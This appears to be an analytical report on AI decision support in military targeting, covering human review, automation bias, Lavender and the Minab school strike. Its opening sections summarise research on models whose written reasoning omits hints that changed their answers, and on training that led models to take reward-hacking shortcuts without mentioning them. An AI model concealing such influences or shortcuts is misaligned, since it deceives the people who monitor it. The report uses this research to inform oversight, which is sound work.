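Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether models acknowledge in their reasoning the hints that change their answers. The study gave 12 models with downloadable weights 498 exam questions with six types of hint, including suggestions from the user, information about how the answer would be graded, and data attached to the question. The hints changed about 29% of answers. In those cases, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family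 and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the type of hint. They acknowledged a user's suggestion in only 53.9% of the cases where it changed their answer. A commander who writes "we think this is a headquarters, please assess" is giving the same kind of hint. If similar rates held for intelligence work, a model would fail to mention the commander's remark in almost half the cases where it changed the assessment. The figure comes from exam questions, which differ greatly from intelligence work, so it is a reason to run the same test on the agency's own system, not an estimate of the result.

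In a keyword count, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but their final answers did so in only about 28.6%. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler possible explanation is that final answers are shorter. In either case, what software displays matters, because users who see only the answer miss most of the acknowledgements, and no user can see them if the supplier withholds the full reasoning.

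These rates depend on who or what marks the cases. In earlier work that Young cites, three automatic methods were used to mark the same 10,276 cases, and the resulting rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A difference that large could change the ranking of two similar models, but it is too small to explain the gap between 40% and 90%.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute what the hint tests measure. They argue that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false, because a few sentences cannot describe everything that happens in a large network. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, whose reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. They then applied other tests to those cases, including one that replaced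 the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have been contributing to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one.

Zaman and Srivastava also let the models answer each question many times. When the hint was a suggestion from a professor, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the model had left the hint out of its other answers to save space. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its answers would also reach 89% over 16 attempts (1 − 0.87^16), and an analyst normally reads one answer. The other two models stayed below 50%, and for hints given as data tags or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference.

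They also found that reasoning that never mentions the hint can still carry part of its influence to the answer, which is more worrying for a reviewer than they suggest. In the headquarters example, the commander's remark might lead the model to describe the antennas at length and omit the playground, and that one-sided description might then produce the conclusion. The reasoning would be faithful in that it contributed to the answer, but it would still hide the fact the reviewer most needs to know, that the request had slanted the argument.

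Written reasoning can still be useful for monitoring. Young cites an argument that it need not match the model's computation exactly, as long as it tends to reveal dangerous behaviour. Someone should act if a model writes that it is favouring the commander's view, but a reviewer learns much less when the model writes nothing of the kind.

### How training can hide shortcuts

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a training run that acted directly on the model's written reasoning as well as on its solutions.

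*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from a training run in which the model's reasoning was visible to the training process. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise means that 100 shortcuts became 126, the number of unmentioned ones went from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the change.

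The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. It still matters to buyers, because someone who compared a model's reasoning before and after such training would get the impression that the model had become more honest. An armed force could require its suppliers to disclose whether their training acts on the model's reasoning in this way.

A common training penalty, which keeps a model from drifting too far from its earlier version, can have an effect similar to that of training on the text. In experiments with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with this penalty learned to take shortcuts while writing as if they were solving the problem.

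Changes in model design may leave less written reasoning to read. The Information reported that OpenAI has begun to use recurrent depth, a technique in which a model repeats some of its internal computation so it can do more work before writing anything. According to *anthropic has some alignment problems*, which discusses the report, the technique can make written reasoning less faithful, but nobody has yet observed this in OpenAI's Astra model.

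### Evidence from inside the model

If the text can mislead, the obvious alternative is to examine the computation. Zaman and Srivastava used three methods that illustrate the state of this work:

- The *logit lens* converts the numbers in a model's middle layers into words, as if each layer were the last. It can reveal that a hinted answer is already influencing the computation before the model has written anything about it.
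- *Causal mediation analysis* separates the effect that a hint has through the written reasoning from the effect it has directly on the answer.
- *Unlearning* adjusts the model's weights until it no longer produces a particular reasoning step, then checks whether its answer changes. If it does, the step probably reflected something the model relied on.

With such methods, a tester can discover that a remark in the request influenced an assessment even though the reasoning never mentions it. This is a real improvement on simply trusting the written reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (October 2026) goes further by trying to detect unfaithful reasoning from the model's own computation.

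These methods can't yet give a reviewer in a headquarters a reliable list of what caused a particular assessment. Their results conflict. One of the three small models did relatively well on the three-dots test and badly on unlearning, while another did the reverse. Most of the detailed results come from short questions with a few possible answers, whereas an assessment that draws on 40 reports has far more possible influences. The methods also require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell their models as a service seldom provide.

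A reviewer without that access can run a version of the hint test. The reviewer removes the commander's remark, runs the request ten times, and compares the results with ten runs that include it. Ten more runs with a harmless rewording show how much the answers vary without a meaningful change. If the model concludes "headquarters" nine times with the remark and three times without it, and the rewording makes no difference, the remark mattered, whatever explanation the model gave. The test takes minutes and doesn't require understanding the network's internals, but it finds only the influences that somebody thought to test.

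### Relying on testing and handlers instead

Given these weaknesses, an armed force might do better not to require explanations at all. Wood gives reasons for this beyond the preference for predictability described earlier. Nobody can read the explanations of an autonomous weapon that is out of contact. When an operator is watching, a short explanation may omit the factor that caused a mistake, while a complete one may take too long to read and require an engineer's training. Commanders may also assume that a soldier who has learned one explainable system can safely operate another, or treat explanations as a formality.

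*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes that an AI system have a handler instead of a "user", on the model of soldiers who work with dogs and know from long familiarity when an animal is likely to misbehave. Wood's own dog, Buddy, sniffs in six ways, one of which means he knows there is food nearby and should be leashed before he finds it. A stranger with a written guide would not do as well, because "faster than usual" means little to someone who doesn't know what is usual. Under this proposal, an armed force would first test an AI system in as many conditions as possible, especially those likely to cause mistakes, and then pair it with a dedicated handler, ideally from training through to deployment.

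The proposal fits some systems much better than others. A dog handler finds out within minutes whether the bag contained explosives. An analyst who confirms labels on satellite pictures seldom learns which vehicles were launchers, so after years of use the analyst may trust the system more without knowing how often it is right. AI systems can also change much faster than dogs. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, acknowledge that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone can fully review the previous version. Maven's users have already had to move from Claude to other models, and any sense they had developed of Claude's mistakes may not apply to its replacements.

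Thorough testing and an experienced handler do not settle whether an individual decision is right. Suppose that 95% of a detector's launcher labels are right in a certain kind of terrain. A commander who sees a lorry labelled as a launcher knows that one in 20 such labels is wrong, but not whether this one is. The 95% figure can justify using the detector, and it is evidence about the lorry, but an attack needs reasons specific to that lorry. Wood partly accepts this, granting that opacity is a particular problem for judging operations both during and after them.

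A handler's knowledge of a model can supply reasons for a decision if the handler can put it into words. A commander who is told "This model mistakes water tankers for launchers near wells" knows to get a second picture. A feeling the handler can't explain is a good enough reason to hold fire, but not to attack.

Independent evidence can also be enough to check a system's output, without an explanation or a handler. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff whose system flags an unarmed person as a threat. Someone watches the footage, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. This works because a camera can show whether a person is carrying a rifle. If the system had flagged the same person as a member of an armed group, the footage might not show whether that was true, and the staff would have to find out what the flag was based on.

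## What human reviewers do with AI recommendations

Armed forces that use AI to recommend targets usually respond to concerns about its mistakes by saying that a person approves each recommendation. This safeguard works only if that person would notice a wrong recommendation and could stop it.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who receives an image of a lorry labelled "missile launcher" needs time to examine it. The reviewer also needs independent information, such as an image from another day or, for an intercepted call, the original recording. Someone who sees only the label and the score can do little except accept them, however much time they have. The reviewer also needs to be able to tell a launcher from a water tanker in a satellite picture, and to know which mistakes the model tends to make.

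Reviewers who find a mistake must have the authority to stop the attack themselves, because a note of concern may go to someone too busy to read it. They must also be able to refuse without penalty or extra work. A headquarters makes approval the easier choice when it counts approved targets per shift, or when it requires a written reason for every refusal but not for approvals.

### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

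Planners can calculate the review time they need in advance. US forces attacked 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. At that pace, reviewing each target for 30 minutes would take 500 hours of work and require 21 reviewers on duty at all times, or 63 people in eight-hour shifts without breaks.

| Review per target | Hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers working at every moment |
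|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | Less than one |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 21 |
| 30 minutes by each of two people | 1,000 | 42 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 84 |

No rule prescribes 30 minutes. A tank in open desert may need two minutes, and a block of flats several hours. The totals are also minimums. Reviewers who reject one recommendation in five have to examine 1,250 to approve 1,000, which takes 625 hours at 30 minutes each. If half of 1,000 recommendations arrive in the first six hours, the headquarters needs 42 reviewers for those hours or has to let a queue build up.

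Staff can spread out the work of reviewing fixed targets by starting before a war, but they can't do this for targets that software finds during the fighting. About 20 people did an Army corps's targeting work with Maven. If they had to review 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift and did nothing else, each target would get less than ten minutes of one person's time.

### Experiments on automation bias

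Reviewers can also make mistakes when they have enough time. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which they act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the software gave no warning. For example, they might not check for a school beside a target because the map doesn't show one. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

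In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested reliance on AI in a national security task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

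In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds that included a suggestion. When the suggestion came from an AI, the rate depended on participants' background in AI, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. If individuals follow the same curve as they learn, a short introductory course could make operators rely on AI more.

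These rates count every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure reliance rather than bias. The task was also hard, which gave participants a good reason to take advice. They were right in only 53% of the practice rounds, where guessing would have given 50%, even though those rounds had no time limit and no hidden parts.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores,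 background in AI and other differences.

Cadets also gave more weight to testing than the civilians did. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the source had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still being tested, while the civilians made almost no distinction.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion is more common than automation bias. The numbers don't seem to support this, because the study appears to have counted people who were already right, and so had no reason to switch, as rejecting the advice. The number of trials counted roughly equals the number of easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice confirmed the participant's first answer.

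Distrust of automated systems can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The cadets' results are encouraging but apply only partly to a headquarters. Cadets are not serving officers, more than half of those invited did not take part, and no lives depended on their answers. They also did not face the fatigue, repetition and pressure from a commander that can come with real operations. The design could not detect errors of omission, and it made participants commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator usually sees the model's box on the image from the start. Error rates in the field could therefore be well above 8%. Civilians and cadets both followed some advice that they could have seen was wrong, so serving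 personnel probably do too, but each force would have to measure how often with its own staff and systems.

Reviewers can find a model's mistakes harder to catch when the model is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The more accurate model may still be safer overall. For example, if one model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 targets and reviewers catch 70 of the mistakes, 30 remain. If a better model is wrong about only 10 and reviewers catch two, eight remain, even though the reviewers contributed much less.

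### When explanations make reviewers worse

Giving reviewers the reasons for a recommendation can make them more likely to accept a wrong one. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of product reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's answers improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement and made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

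*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats. Participants who could see how a simple model calculated its prices were worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual flats than those who saw only the results. The extra detail seems to have distracted them.

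Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, people followed wrong advice less often when an explanation made the suggested route easy to verify. For the lorry, a link to a second, dated image would make checking easier, while a paragraph on why the cylinder matters would mostly give the reviewer more to read.

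The broadest evidence on human and AI teams is a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. Showing people explanations or confidence scores did not significantly change the average result.

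Whether people and an AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better to begin with. In an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People seem to be better at judging when to overrule an AI if they are good at the task themselves.

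If a detector is more accurate than the staff who check it, their review may therefore make the results less accurate. But a missed launcher and a bombed school each count as one error in that measure. A reviewer who can only veto targets cannot add a wrong one to the list, and a commander may reasonably accept several mistaken vetoes, which let some real targets escape, for each veto that prevents an unlawful attack. Few of the pooled experiments resembled military work, so they can't establish how many mistaken vetoes are acceptable.

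### The Patriot accidents of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing all three people on board. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because standard practice favoured automatic settings.

On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning from a mission. According to the inquiry findings that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The Tornado's identification signal was apparently not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. Their own communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked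 a wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown them that the aircraft was friendly. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

This crew had the authority to hold fire, but little time, no good second source of information and little idea of how the system went wrong. Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after its software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre (2018) writes in *Army of None* that the officer in charge had ordered the launchers made ready. The officer still expected to decide whether to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched without that decision.

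The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that friendly aircraft had outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen somewhere. An operator who knew the ratio would also have had reason to doubt an alarm, especially one that no other source confirmed.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The reported problem with Lavender, the Israeli system that rated residents of Gaza, was reviewing its recommendations on a large scale. Abraham (2024) wrote in *‘Lavender’*, a +972 Magazine report based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the software had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, to check that the target was male. The army reportedly knew that the system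 was wrong in about 10% of cases.

The officers assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. The voice check could therefore catch wrongly marked women but not wrongly marked men. According to one officer, most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a militant had given to a son, a brother or someone else. If the new user was a man, his voice would pass the check.

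Abraham reports that the 10% error rate came from a manual check of several hundred of Lavender's selections about two weeks into the war. That sample size is reasonable, since a random sample of 300 would usually come within three or four percentage points of the true rate. But the check tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, not whether they were fighters, and the training data reportedly included civil defence workers. Officers also lowered the cut-off on days when they ran out of targets, and at times the system then marked police and civil defence staff. The 10% figure does not apply to those lower cut-offs. One officer recalled superiors shouting for more targets, pressure that would make it harder to refuse a recommendation.

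Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes 206 hours. At 30 minutes each, the checks would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 23 days for 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The army might have had other work for those analysts, but the calculation shows that the length of the checks depended on priorities as well as time. One officer who defended the practice told Abraham that junior suspects were not worth the manpower.

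The Israeli army says it attacked 15,000 targets of all kinds in the first 35 days of the war, according to Ben Daniel (2026) in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. That is about 430 a day. If each check took 30 minutes, nine reviewers would have to be on duty at all times. Ben Daniel argues that when staff approve targets in seconds, we can learn very little from a human signature about who is being killed or why.

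The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies the main claims. In its response to the Guardian, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and said its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. It repeated much of this after the film *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) presented testimony from people involved in the strikes. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports the IDF's reply of 1 October, which said that AI had "never independently selected targets", that authorised intelligence officers identify them, and that operational commanders decide whether to strike. The IDF added that most of the interviewees knew only the early intelligence stages and not the later approval process.

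Parts of the two accounts are compatible. Even if an officer approves a name after only 20 seconds, the AI has not selected the target "independently", and officers may skip an examination that a directive requires. The point about later stages has some force, because a commander could reject a name that an intelligence officer had approved. Abraham's source also says that each strike depended on a check of expected civilian harm, but that check would not show whether the man was a militant. The denial that AI predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham describes, in which the head of an army AI centre presented software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants.

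Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting how much confidence commanders required under Israel's rules of engagement. If they are right, the most important human decision was where to set the cut-off, and reviewing names one at a time would not have revealed that choice. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims without access to the army's systems.

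### What might make review work better

Software can show a confidence score together with its basis, for example "launcher; right in 80% of 400 test images of desert; never tested in towns". Cadets took such information into account, at least when it was simplified to "tested" or "still being tested". In the nine-country study, the same wording raised the rate at which people switched to AI advice by less than two percentage points. Staff therefore need to be trained in what the basis means and told what to do when it doesn't fit the case.

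Another remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar designs on 199 people who used AI advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. These designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it, and participants liked the most effective ones least. An armed force that selects software by asking operators what they prefer might therefore reject the safer version. Having reviewers judge first also requires hiding the box the model draws on an image, which is practical for a single image but not when the model has picked that image from thousands.

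Managers can also plant errors in the work, as airports add pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags. This keeps mistakes from becoming so rare that people stop expecting them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Seeding the AI's recommendations with known errors also measures whether review works. If reviewers stop 18 of 24 seeded targets in a month, they catch about 75%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 53% to 90%. Without known errors, a low refusal rate could mean either that the model is excellent or that reviewers are approving its recommendations without checking them. Software must block every seeded target from reaching a weapon, even if a reviewer approves it.

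A second reviewer helps less than one might expect when both reviewers read the same file. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 of every 100 wrong targets. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss only four. But if nothing in the file reveals the mistake in 15 of those 20 cases, the second reviewer can't catch those 15 either, and the money may be better spent on a second source. When two people do review a target, the second should not see the first one's answer.

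Spending longer on doubtful cases need not reduce the number of attacks much. Reviewing 800 clear targets for ten minutes each and 200 doubtful ones for two hours each takes 533 hours, compared with 500 hours for reviewing all 1,000 for half an hour each. The difficulty is identifying the doubtful cases. Sorting by the model's own confidence score would give the least review time to the errors with the highest scores. Better signs of doubt are an old database entry, a single source, a building of a normally civilian type, or a target chosen because of who a person is believed to be. The school in Minab would have received the longer review because its database entry was old.

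The remedies with the best evidence are planting known errors among the AI's recommendations and having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's, though most of that evidence comes from civilian research. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues concludes that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. These remedies take time, so a headquarters that adopts them without adding reviewers or reducing the number of targets will shorten each check.

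### Meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment

Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about what to call adequate human involvement. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. By the next year it was central to UN talks on autonomous weapons, but states have never agreed on a definition, and the phrase is not part of the law of war. Liu and Xu say that meaningful human control requires people to understand how a system makes decisions, have enough time for an informed choice, and be able to intervene effectively.

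The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two abstract conditions in 2018. The process that leads to an action must respond to reasons for and against that action, and a person must be answerable for the process. A targeting process would fail the first condition if it continued unchanged after a school bus arrived.

The United States objects that "meaningful human control" is subjective and vague, and prefers the wording of Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment". "Appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", so the real disagreement is about "control". American officials argue that people can exercise judgment without controlling a weapon by hand, and that the right level of involvement varies with the weapon and the situation.

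A Patriot commander facing a salvo of missiles may switch the system to automatic because no crew could react in time. The commander has exercised judgement over the use of force, even though nobody will decide on each launch. Supporters of meaningful control would also ask whether the commander knew how often the system mistakes aircraft for missiles, had limited when and where it could fire, and could still stop it. The American wording allows those questions but does not require anyone to ask them.

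By contrast, an operator with a veto button and 20 seconds to decide can stop an attack but has no information to judge it by. Either phrase could be stretched to cover this case, since a person does approve every strike. Both phrases also come from the debate about autonomous weapons, where the main worry is that no person decides. For decision support, inspectors would learn more from how long reviewers spend on each target, what evidence they see on screen, and what happened to the last reviewer who rejected a recommendation.

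## Records, investigations and outside overseers

A decision record covers what people knew and saw, what the software recommended, what staff checked and who approved the result. A good record lets someone who was not present reconstruct the decision, including any mistakes. An inspector can find out how long a reviewer spent on a target, or what was on the screen, only if the software stored that information at the time.

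### What a decision record must hold

Suppose a commander approved a strike on the lorry that a model had labelled "missile launcher", and the lorry was in fact a water tanker. A year later, an investigator opens this invented record:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs and dates | Satellite image of 2 March; intercepted call of 3 March; database entry last verified in June 2021 |
| Versions | Detector 4.2; language model and its instructions as of 1 March; target database as of 09:00 on 4 March |
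| Scores and threshold | "Launcher" 0.91, "water tanker" 0.07; display threshold 0.60 |
| Screen | Copy of what the approver saw, with a yellow warning beside the old database entry |
| Time | File opened at 09:12:05, strike approved at 09:13:50; second image not opened |
| Objections | Analyst at 08:40: "Could be a tanker, need a newer image"; no reply |
| Changes | User 31 changed the site label from "depot" to "launch site" at 08:55 and gave no source |
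| Approver | Name, authority to approve, and reason for going ahead despite the warning |

The score is one of the least useful entries. The investigator learns more from the 105 seconds, the unopened image and the unanswered objection. The history of changes also matters, because without it the investigator would find "launch site" in the database and assume the approver had good grounds. The copy of the screen matters because a warning can be in a database for years on a tab that nobody opens.

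The recorded time a file was open may not show how long officers considered the target. The file may have been open with no one looking at it, or two officers may have discussed the target for ten minutes before either opened it. The record should also include targets that reviewers rejected, so that the investigator can tell whether this approver refused one target in five that day or none in 200.

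Limited storage is not a good reason to leave things out of the record. At 50 megabytes per target, enough for several images and a copy of the screen, 1,000 targets would take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. The main burden is staff time. Software can log versions, scores and times automatically, so people should have to type only their objections and reasons.

### Why running the model again may give a different answer

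Investigators often cannot reproduce a language model's output by giving the same inputs to the same model. Most systems choose each word partly at random, so two runs of one request can differ from the first sentence. Even with the random choice switched off, rounding errors can change the result. A computer that keeps three digits will calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it adds from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. The servers that run language models process many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the sums. When two words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference decides which one the model writes, and everything after it may change.

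In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same request 1,000 times with random choice turned off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the software so that other requests no longer affected the order of calculation, all 1,000 answers were identical. An armed force could require the same consistency from its suppliers, though the software would run more slowly.

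Even when a model's arithmetic is repeatable, a rerun won't reliably reproduce the original output if the inputs have changed. A model that searches a database will find current entries rather than those from the day of the strike, and the supplier may have changed the model's instructions or withdrawn the model. An image detector is easier to rerun because it usually works on one stored picture, although an object close to the detection threshold may appear in one run and not in another. Investigators can use repeated runs to learn how typical an output was, but they need the stored output to establish what the commander read.

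### Logs that reveal tampering

After a disaster, some of the people who control the log may want to change it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and altering one comma produces a completely different fingerprint. Each new entry in the chain includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone later deletes an analyst's objection, the fingerprint stored in the next entry no longer matches the entry that now comes before it.

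Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change. To prevent this, the software has to send the latest fingerprint to an outside body, such as an inspector general, every few minutes. A rewritten log then won't match the fingerprint that the outside body holds. The outside body doesn't need to see any secrets, because nobody can work out the text from its fingerprint, as long as the software adds a random number to short entries that people could otherwise guess.

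The method reveals changes to a record but cannot prevent them. It also doesn't protect against entries that were false from the start, or capture objections that the analyst raised only in conversation.

### The strike on the school in Minab

US and Israeli attacks on Iran began at about 9:40 am on 28 February 2026, a school day. Teachers at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, near the Strait of Hormuz, phoned parents to collect their children. The provincial governor put the strike on the school at around 10:45, but in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a father said he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. The missile was almost certainly American, because only US forces were using Tomahawks and Just Security cites a verified video of one hitting the naval base next door that day. According to most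 accounts, two missiles hit the school, although Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) could not establish the number.

Counts of the dead also differ. The Associated Press gives figures from Airwars, a London group that documents civilian deaths. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final count, and *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) gives the UN mission's count. The New York Times (2026) reported an early figure from Iranian officials. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives the highest count, citing Iranian state media.

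| Who counted | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor | 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child |
| Airwars | 157 identified by name, 123 of them children; possible total 157–168 |
| UN mission | More than 150, about 120 of them children |
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, as CNN cites them | 182 (168 children and 14 adults) |

The lower counts have the best support. Airwars spent months matching names to victims, and the prosecutor reached almost the same total despite working for a government with a strong incentive to publish a high number. Other Iranian media reports give 168 as the total number of dead, so "168 children" is probably a misreading of that figure.

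### The old entry and the lost note

The school building was once part of the naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times found from satellite images that a fence went up between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were also removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was marked out and the walls were painted blue and pink. The US target database still listed the building as military.

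The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps that database, in which each site has a number and one agency responsible for keeping its information up to date. The Washington Post's source said the agency responsible for this site was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff at Central Command. Officials were still unsure after the strike, which may be part of the problem. The database dates from the 1980s and depends on manual entry, and its replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times.

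In 2019, one analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a separate digital tool that was not linked to the target database, so the people who developed targets never saw the note. The Decoder describes the note as a remark about changes, while an official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. The official's account would be much more serious, because anyone reading a remark about new walls would still have had to work out what they meant.

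The age of the planners' imagery may have mattered less than many reports imply. The imagery was reportedly seven years old, which dates it to about 2019. But a commercial image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). If both reports are right, the school was probably visible in the planners' imagery too, and nobody looked at it closely enough.

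Other checks should have caught the error. Officers who receive old DIA data are supposed to compare it with newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. They can also put the intelligence behind a target through a formal vetting process, but this is optional. A former senior official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is not publicly known whether Central Command used it. None of the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm looked at the site beforehand. They had lost about 90% of their staff over several years, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one.

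The most damaging report is The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which cites CNN. It describes alerts in the target-development software that prompted staff to verify old intelligence again. Senior commanders went ahead anyway, and two of CNN's sources gave the reason as "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. All the sources are anonymous, and they have not said how many other targets had the same alert. If most of the list was out of date, staff would have seen the alert on most targets and had trouble telling which warnings to act on first.

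Targeting errors caused by old data and a missing check predate military AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade and gave the military the address of the Chinese embassy instead. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three people.

### What AI contributed

In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based on interviews with former officers and people familiar with the campaign. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, but the base was a fixed site that planners had probably listed years before. Albergotti added that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a web search could have turned up the school.

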